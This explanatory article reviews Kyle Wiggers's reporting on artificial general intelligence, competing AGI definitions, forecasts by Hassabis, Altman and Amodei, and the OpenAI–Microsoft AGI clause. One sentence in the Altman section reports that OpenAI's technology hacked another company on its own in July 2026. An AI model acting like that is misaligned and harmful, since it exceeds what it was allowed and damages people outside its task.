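# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on artificial general intelligence, 2018 to 2025

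## Who Kyle Wiggers is and what AGI means

Kyle Wiggers is a journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the technology news sites VentureBeat and then TechCrunch until June 2025. That beat included artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The people promising to build AGI did not agree on how to define it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade in which AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

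Wiggers graduated from Ohio University. Before VentureBeat, he worked at the gadget sites XDA Developers and Digital Trends, and at Fatherly as a search engine optimization (SEO) editor. By early 2022 he was a senior staff writer at VentureBeat, living in New York and writing about AI. Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, gave his start date at TechCrunch as 28 March 2022. He joined as a senior reporter and later became AI editor, a promotion Roush (2025) reported on 13 March 2025 in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*. He held the post for about three months. On 6 June, Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, wrote that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job, but did not name the employer.

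This account of Wiggers's own writing rests on VentureBeat articles, because his TechCrunch articles were not available to read. The missing articles include everything he published between March 2022 and June 2025, so no judgement here about his reporting extends to those years. Two of the VentureBeat articles, from 2018 and 2020, carry no byline in their archived form. They fit the subject he covered for the site, but his authorship of them is unconfirmed.

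### AGI and superintelligence

For most of AI's history, systems that outperformed people did so at only one task. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes systems with much broader abilities. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technologies for systems that would rival the human brain and could serve almost anywhere an operation needed human intelligence. Four years later, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. He did not know of Gubrud's article, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

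The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to chess and similar puzzles. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight against everyone with narrower goals, and she points out that some of those goals later helped the whole field.

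The meaning of AGI has also changed. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. But computers turned out to be good at much that people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at much that people find easy, such as turning a doorknob, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox. As robots continued to struggle with objects, Mitchell says, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. They came to cover roughly the work a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

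Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use AGI to mean a system about as intelligent as a single human, one that reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already beat people at many tasks and lag at others, so a model that reaches the median on its weaker tasks will be far above it on the rest and would not resemble an average person.

Superintelligence is the next step up from AGI. TIME quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the idea popular, defining it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Like AGI, superintelligence requires breadth, so AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't qualify even though it outdoes every scientist at that task.

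Genewein and colleagues set a very high bar for superintelligence. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

The same researchers base both terms on a single scale, the Legg-Hutter score. It is an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. The score is theoretical, and they do not use it to grade real systems. On this scale, intelligence is a continuum with no natural point where AGI begins, so somebody has to choose one.

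### Three definitions

In December 2018, VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis: AGI is nowhere close to being a reality* described AGI as "systems that could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human can". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" when announcing a safety paper from Google DeepMind.

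| Wording | How much | Of what | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, 2018 | any | intellectual tasks | successfully, as a human can |
| OpenAI, charter | most | economically valuable work | better than humans, with high autonomy |
| Google, 2025 | most | cognitive tasks | at least as well as humans |

The definitions set different requirements, though they sound alike. Under VentureBeat's "any", a machine doesn't qualify if there is even one intellectual task that people can do and it can't. Under "most", it can fail at many tasks and still qualify. OpenAI's definition covers only work that people pay for, and it requires the system to outperform people, while Google's requires only that it match them.

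Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind compared nine such definitions in *Position* and proposed a common set of levels. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The group judged that "Competent" fits many existing definitions, including Legg's, and matched OpenAI's definition with "Exceptional", two levels higher. On that reading, a company could reach AGI by Legg's definition and still be far from it by OpenAI's.

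"Humans" is as vague as "most". Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing would compare it with people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, at the same company in 2026, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice matters a lot for specialised work. Matching the median translator of Finnish is hard, but almost any system can match the median adult, who can't translate Finnish at all.

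A single publisher may also use more than one definition. VentureBeat's 2020 article *Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio: Self-supervised learning is the key to human-level intelligence* defined AGI as a machine's "capacity to understand or learn from any task", whereas the 2018 wording was about performing tasks rather than learning from them (LeCun rejected the term altogether). OpenAI has also used the term loosely. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on its website as of 2024, describes AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in April 2026 in Altman (2026), *Our principles*, promising that AGI would benefit all of humanity but not defining the term.

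### A worked example

An imaginary system can do most paid desk work. It closes a company's books, drafts contracts, tests software and answers customers, without supervision and better than the people who now do those jobs. But it cannot learn to fold a shirt with a robot arm, however many demonstrations it gets.

This is AGI by Google's wording, because folding a shirt is a physical task. Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

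Under OpenAI's definition, the answer depends on how "most" work is measured, which the charter doesn't specify. If desk work earns 60 per cent of all wages and the system outperforms people at nine-tenths of it, the system covers 54 per cent of paid work by value and counts as AGI. If desk work earns only half of all wages, the same system covers 45 per cent and doesn't count. Measuring by hours worked instead of wages could change the result again, because desk work and building work may not pay the same per hour.

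Under VentureBeat's 2018 definition of AGI, a machine that cannot learn to fold a shirt from a demonstration fails if learning a movement that way counts as an "intellectual" task. The 2020 definition is easier to apply because the same machine fails whether or not the task is intellectual, since AGI must be able to learn any task.

Suppose the same system could not learn any new skill until engineers retrained it. A clerk could learn a new tax form in an afternoon, but the system could not handle it until its next version. The system may still satisfy OpenAI's charter, as long as it outperforms people at most paid work. It would fail VentureBeat's 2018 test, because learning a form is an intellectual task that humans can do. Google DeepMind's one-sentence definition, "most cognitive tasks", might include the system, but the fuller account by Morris and colleagues would exclude it, because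 they count the ability to learn new tasks among the key prerequisites for generality.

Reporting under Wiggers's name has been used as evidence in a dispute about whether OpenAI's definition of AGI includes physical work. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues concede that "economically valuable work" might imply robotics. They argue that OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because it shut its robotics division in 2021, and they cite "Wiggers, 2021" for the closure. The reference is probably to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*.

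OpenAI's closure of its robotics division is fairly weak evidence that physical work falls outside the definition of AGI, though that is no fault of the reporting. In the VentureBeat article, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba attributed the closure to the shortage of data in robotics compared with other fields. That is a reason to work on something else first, and it leaves open whether a finished AGI should be able to stack shelves. In June 2024, *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reported that the company was hiring for a robotics team again. If the closure counted as evidence that physical work is excluded, the reopening should count as evidence that it is included, so probably neither decision tells us much about the definition.

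Researchers have disagreed in the same way about real systems. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's leading language models already were AGIs, because they could discuss almost anything and take on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of models at the lowest level of AGI, "Emerging AGI", because a model that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough at it. Both sides accepted that the models were general but disagreed about whether generality was enough.

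In a more systematic version of this exercise, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a psychological profile, efficiency in learning new skills, or DeepMind's levels. It could not be decided under an economic definition without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge. The spread among them is harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure success so differently.

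### Dates without definitions

This matters to a reporter because nobody can check a forecast of AGI that doesn't define it. Suppose a chief executive says that AGI will arrive by 2027, and 2027 ends with a system like the one in the example. The executive can claim to have been right because of the contracts and the software, while a critic can disagree because of the shirt. Readers can't settle the dispute from the original article unless the reporter asked at the time which tasks, which people and how much of the work the executive meant.

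The size of the effect is easy to underrate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and its human authors revised and checked, give the results of a large survey of AI researchers from 2023. Asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the researchers gave a median date of 2047. For "full automation of labour" it was 2116. The two phrases might pass for synonyms in a news story, and they are 69 years apart. (Part of the difference is that full automation requires businesses to put the machines to work, as well as someone to build them.)

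Even careful writers word the definition inconsistently. TIME reported that researchers in the largest such survey saw a 10 per cent chance of AI outperforming humans on "most tasks" by 2027. Aguilera Briones gives the same probability and year for machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person. A reader checking the forecast in 2027 would get different answers depending on which of these they had read.

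A predicted date for AGI can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects jobs and productivity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI might arrive. Precise definitions can also skew forecasts. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public predict events and are later scored, have to write exact criteria for what will count as AGI. These criteria describe something narrower than most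 people mean by the word, and therefore easier to achieve, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI, as the site defines it, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

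## Interviews with AI researchers at VentureBeat, 2018 to 2022

In VentureBeat's December 2018 article on AGI, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, talked mostly about what the AI of the day couldn't do. Neither gave a date for AGI. The limits they named were specific, so the article is easier to check now than many forecasts. It isn't certain that Wiggers wrote this article or VentureBeat's 2020 one on Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

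### Hinton and Hassabis in 2018

Most of the systems they discussed were deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections called weights. Researchers train them by backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams described in a 1986 paper. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error, then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The program changes every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process many times. Berruti, Nel and Whiteman (2020) note in *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, written for the consultancy McKinsey, that another 26 years passed before there was enough computing power and data to use the method at scale.

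Hassabis told VentureBeat at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, that "there's still much further to go." That month DeepMind had published a paper on AlphaZero, a program that beat celebrated players at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Hassabis played down what this meant for AGI. In a board game, a program can easily learn which position follows from each move, so it can plan ahead. The real world is much harder to predict, and therefore to plan in.

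He also thought that machines learned too slowly. A person trying an Atari game soon recognises that a cluster of pixels is something to run away from, whereas a program has to learn to see before it can learn to play. Wiggers added that AlphaZero trained for about 700,000 steps of 4,096 board positions each, or almost 2.9 billion positions, on thousands of specialised chips. Skills also didn't carry over well. OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 every day and still struggled with anything outside the game.

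Hinton criticized reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind these programs, in which the software receives a reward when it does well. He called the reward "wimpy", because a single number that arrives only now and then has to guide changes to millions or even trillions of weights. Engineers could compensate with vast amounts of computing, but that didn't appeal to him, and he thought researchers needed "better insights". He suggested a hierarchy like a company's. If the chief executive only hears once a quarter whether the company made money, the staff can't learn much from it. But if the chief executive sets goals for the vice presidents, each of them can learn from their goal, even if it turns out to be a bad one. Parts of an AI system could likewise set goals for other parts, though they would need some kind of language to do it.

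Hinton objected to picturing AGI as a "single robot" that is suddenly smarter than you. He expected AI assistants to take over more and more routine tasks instead, but he did not tell VentureBeat that AGI was far off. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that AGI would stay mostly "myopic" in its understanding of the world. A system that met the article's own definition of AGI couldn't be myopic, so the reporter probably wrote "AGI" where Hinton meant ordinary AI.

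Nearly all the doubt about AGI in the article comes from the two researchers. The reporter supported it with training figures and wrote, without attribution, that most AI systems "don't scale very well". The article quoted nobody who expected AGI soon, although some people did. Berruti and colleagues cite a 2017 talk in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive until 2300. Hassabis and Hinton's caution was not unusual, though. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the median estimate among AI researchers in the 2010s was the second half of this century.

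Wiggers did more independent reporting on bias. Hinton said that engineers could model the biases in data and counteract them fairly easily, and Wiggers gave evidence of how bad the problem was. One model labelled a white bride in a Western dress "bride" and an Asian bride in ethnic dress "performance art". Amazon's face recognition service wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police mugshots, in a test whose accuracy Amazon disputes.

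The reporter was less critical of business forecasts, and repeated without comment a projection from the research firm Forrester that automation would eliminate roughly 10 per cent of US jobs in 2019. US employment grew that year. So if Wiggers did write the article, it is evidence that he reported other people's scepticism about AGI, but only weak evidence that he was a sceptic himself.

### How the headline spread

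The headline attributed to Hinton and Hassabis the claim that AGI is "nowhere close to being a reality", but neither man uses the words "nowhere close" in the article. The closest wording is Hassabis's "much further to go" and the reporter's paraphrase that AGI was far from being around the corner. Editors often write headlines, so the phrase may not be the reporter's either.

On 26 December 2018 the discussion site Slashdot linked to the story under the headline *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. VentureBeat's headline had attributed this opinion to two people by name. Slashdot dropped both names, so its headline stated the opinion as fact, but the summary underneath kept the attributions.

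In April 2020, Berruti and colleagues again named Hinton and Hassabis, writing that they "have stated that AGI is nowhere close to reality", but gave no source. The wording is so close to the headline that Berruti and colleagues probably took it from there, directly or at second hand. If so, they attributed to Hinton a phrase that a headline writer had written 16 months earlier.

Quotations of Wiggers in other publications are also a poor guide to his own views. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, the trade publication MediaPost quoted him in a roundup of the coverage, but only on who had founded OpenAI, not on whether he thought the company could build AGI.

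### LeCun and Bengio in 2020

The 2020 article covers an online conference session, not an interview. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Bengio directed an AI institute in Montreal. Both had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They thought self-supervised learning could lead to more humanlike AI.

In supervised learning, people label the examples that a model learns from. In self-supervised learning, the training program hides part of the data and the model predicts it from the rest, so no one has to label the data. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra give the example of a sentence about one animal chasing another across the savanna. A model can fill in the gaps only if it has learned something about lions and antelopes. Hinton had predicted in 2018 that future AI would mostly learn without labels. He told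 VentureBeat that people mostly learn this way, and that nobody sticks an electrode into your brain to tell it what you are looking at.

LeCun's main worry was how models handle uncertainty. When a missing word could be "lion" or "cheetah", a model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but it can't do this for the next frame of a video because there are infinitely many possible frames. LeCun suggested using energy-based models, which Wiggers described as learning "the mathematical elements of a data set" and trying to generate similar data.

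This description leaves out why the idea might help. LeCun and Misra explain that an energy-based model takes two things, such as a video clip and a possible continuation, and produces one number for how badly they fit together. It doesn't have to list every possible continuation. Training the model to give low numbers to pairs that match is fairly simple, but getting it to give high numbers to pairs that don't is hard, because some networks can learn to ignore their inputs and treat every pair as a match.

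Wiggers wrote that LeCun thought even self-supervised learning and lessons from neurobiology wouldn't be enough to achieve AGI. LeCun objected to the concept itself, saying "there is no such thing as general intelligence" because even human intelligence is very specialised. He was happy to talk about rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence.

LeCun has since made the argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Goldfeder, Wyder and others (2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player of all time, but he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess, and it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays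 much better. They would replace AGI with a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set, so LeCun's rejection of the term doesn't mean he expects less of machines.

Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in theory, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points could be right, but neither is a forecast, because a machine could match people whether or not people count as general.

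The reporter introduced Bengio's view with "But", as if Bengio were answering LeCun. Bengio expected that machines would eventually acquire all kinds of knowledge about the world without experiencing it, probably in a form that can be put into words, much as people learn from their culture. He also hoped that research on consciousness would show how the brain handles high-level concepts. None of this conflicts with LeCun's claim about general intelligence, and the article doesn't quote Bengio on AGI.

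They later disagreed about it. Bengio co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Goldfeder and colleagues reject that definition as unnecessarily narrow, and as inconsistent because, they argue, human cognition isn't general.

### Hassabis's changing forecasts

LeCun's views have hardly changed since 2020, while Hassabis's have changed a lot. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, LeCun was still saying that AI would never reach human level by training on text alone (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

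Hassabis's first forecast to attract much notice after the 2018 interview came in May 2023, when he said AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Bove, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, 2023). In a December 2025 interview he said 5 to 10 years (Axios, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*, 2025), and he gave the same range at Davos a month later. By May 2026 he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 possible (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In June he forecast three to five years (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026), and in October he shortened that to two or three (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

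| Date of forecast | Time to AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | "much further to go" | none given |
| May 2023 | a few years, maybe within a decade | by 2033 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026 | about four years, or sooner | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 or 2029 |

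Between 2023 and January 2026, the last year of his range moved from 2033 to 2036, so it stayed about ten years away. Within the next nine months, the whole range moved earlier.

He doesn't seem to have done this by weakening his definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues quote an earlier definition of his, under which AGI could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". At Davos he said AGI would need all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of AI agents. He also admitted to choosing "a little bit provocative" terms, such as "foothills of the singularity", to get governments and economists to prepare. He wasn't talking about dates, but an early date can serve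 the same purpose.

At Davos Hassabis also said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, much like the 2018 headline. He evidently thought this was compatible with AGI arriving in as little as five years. "Nowhere near" describes how much the systems still lack, and how long that takes to fix depends on the speed of progress, so even AGI in 2028 wouldn't prove that the 2018 headline was wrong when it appeared.

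### What has held up since 2018

The researchers' account of what AI lacked has held up fairly well. In January 2026, Kahn reported that Hassabis listed the remaining gaps as learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Hassabis had raised planning and slow learning with VentureBeat seven years earlier, and Hinton had talked about the need for better memory, though he meant short-term memory.

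The complaint that skills don't carry over from one domain to another is now out of date. LeCun, a critic of language models, said at Davos that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code. Hinton's dislike of solving problems with vast amounts of computing is also dated. In April 2026, according to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, although he had said in January that AGI might still need "one or two more breakthroughs".

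Wiggers's own best judgement was that the Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced the year before, "could be a step in the right direction". Hinton explained that it lets groups of units send information only to the units that can use it. Transformers later became the basis of today's large language models.

Hinton's views have changed the most. In 2018 he said of future AI that "it's not going to replace you". In 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and he expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*.

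## Lab leaders' definitions and forecasts, 2023 to 2026

While Wiggers was at TechCrunch, the heads of the largest AI companies began to predict when AGI and superintelligence would arrive. Their forecasts appear in their essays, company announcements and other outlets' reporting. Some of the predicted dates have now arrived.

### Sam Altman's forecasts

According to a list of forecasts on the researcher Lockwood's website, OpenAI said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, pointed out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days almost 14. Counting from Altman's post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038.

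In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He gave no date in the post, but TIME reported that he told Bloomberg AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029. He also told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

Two weeks after the blog post, Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x", and said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. OpenAI employees had been posting hints about new models, and some fans had concluded that the company had secretly built AGI, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025).

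This doesn't contradict the January post, since people can know how to build something before they have built it. But Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, wrote that same week that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", which is harder to reconcile with knowing how to build AGI. Outside OpenAI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed that AGI was basically solved, and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, thought the uncertainty was too high for any categorical statement.

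In a February 2025 post, Altman called AGI "weakly defined" and described it as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This standard is lower than the one in OpenAI's charter, because the system only has to match people, and only in "many" fields. He also predicted that the cost of using a given level of AI would fall about tenfold every year, which is much easier to check than his definition. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, so Altman was roughly right.

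The date of 2030 comes from a September 2025 interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, in which Altman said he would be "very surprised" if by then there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported this as a forecast of AI overtaking human intelligence, which isn't quite what he said. A model can do something people can't without overtaking human intelligence, as AlphaFold already does. Altman also presumably expected such models before 2030, since he would be very surprised if they didn't exist by then. In the same interview, he said AI might plausibly make discoveries beyond human reach in "another couple of years", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence.

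| When he spoke | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | superintelligence | "a few thousand days", perhaps longer |
| January 2025 | AGI | probably by January 2029 |
| June 2025 | systems that "figure out novel insights" | probably 2026 |
| June 2025 | robots that do tasks in the real world | possibly 2027 |
| September 2025 | models that do things people can't | by 2030 |
| Autumn 2025 | a fully autonomous AI researcher | by March 2028 |
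| December 2026 | the singularity | very soon |

Hassabis repeatedly gave dates for AGI, so readers can see how his forecast changed. Altman kept changing what he was forecasting, so it is hard to tell whether he became more or less optimistic.

Altman's use of "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and understanding, is no more consistent. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026, days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Yet in December 2026 Altman told a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold. Altman also told the podcast that he wasn't very confident that fully self-improving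 AI would go well, and that it would need limits on how fast and how far it could go.

### The AGI clause

In a footnote to his February 2025 post, Altman wrote that by using the term AGI he didn't intend to "alter or interpret" the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He called the footnote silly, but a lot of money depended on those definitions.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a more concrete test of AGI than the wording of OpenAI's charter.

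In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the requirement that AGI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. TechCrunch also summarised The Information's report, but the author of that summary is unconfirmed, so it can't be used as evidence of Wiggers's views.

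The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a limit on what investors could earn than as a measure of intelligence. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and saying "bye". Profit is a poor test of AGI because it depends on prices and competition as well as on what a system can do. Of two equally capable systems, one could pass and the other fail because it had a cheaper rival.

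The word "able" also left a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so AGI was many years away if the company had to earn the money first. It could have declared AGI much sooner if a convincing projection was enough. The decision lay within the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board, TIME wrote, citing The Information, even though OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

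In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement that partly fixed this. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration also mattered less, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. But Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end with AGI.

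The companies didn't define AGI, name the panel's members or publish any criteria. The Decoder criticised this in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The two companies could have dropped the term when they renegotiated their contract, but they kept it.

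Six months later OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have dropped the AGI clause. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both took it to mean that the clause was no longer in force.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
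| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |

Willison is almost certainly right about the payments and the exclusive licence. The announcement doesn't settle the question for the research methods, but Microsoft's rights to those were due to end by 2030 anyway.

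### Dario Amodei and powerful AI

Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI employee who runs the rival company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defined it as a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch.
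- It can do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, including directing experiments, and does it better than the most capable humans.
- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
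- The copies can work separately or together, as people do.

He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is a much higher standard than Google's definition of AGI.

Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he told Bloomberg 2026 was the earliest date, not necessarily the most likely one. He could imagine obstacles delaying it for 100 years, but he would bet on this decade.

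By late 2026, AI had clearly met part of the definition. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. In a network where each link has a numerical weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on 23 November. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

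That closely matches Amodei's example of proving unsolved theorems, and it bears out Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026. In a blog post two days later, Aaronson said that such use of AI had become standard. He mentioned another AI-assisted result, on quantum computing, that would have been one of the best of 2025 and that he had almost forgotten within days.

AI agents can also work together for days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this is better evidence of sustained teamwork than of originality. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent as more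 than 800,000 lines of code in three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the work. But this was a rewrite, and Amodei's definition requires writing difficult software from scratch.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI is better than the most capable humans at everything done on a computer. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best forecasting bots. AI does worse at judging research, a skill it would probably need to direct experiments. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals 92 times. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with two newer models, one scored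 near chance and the other below it.

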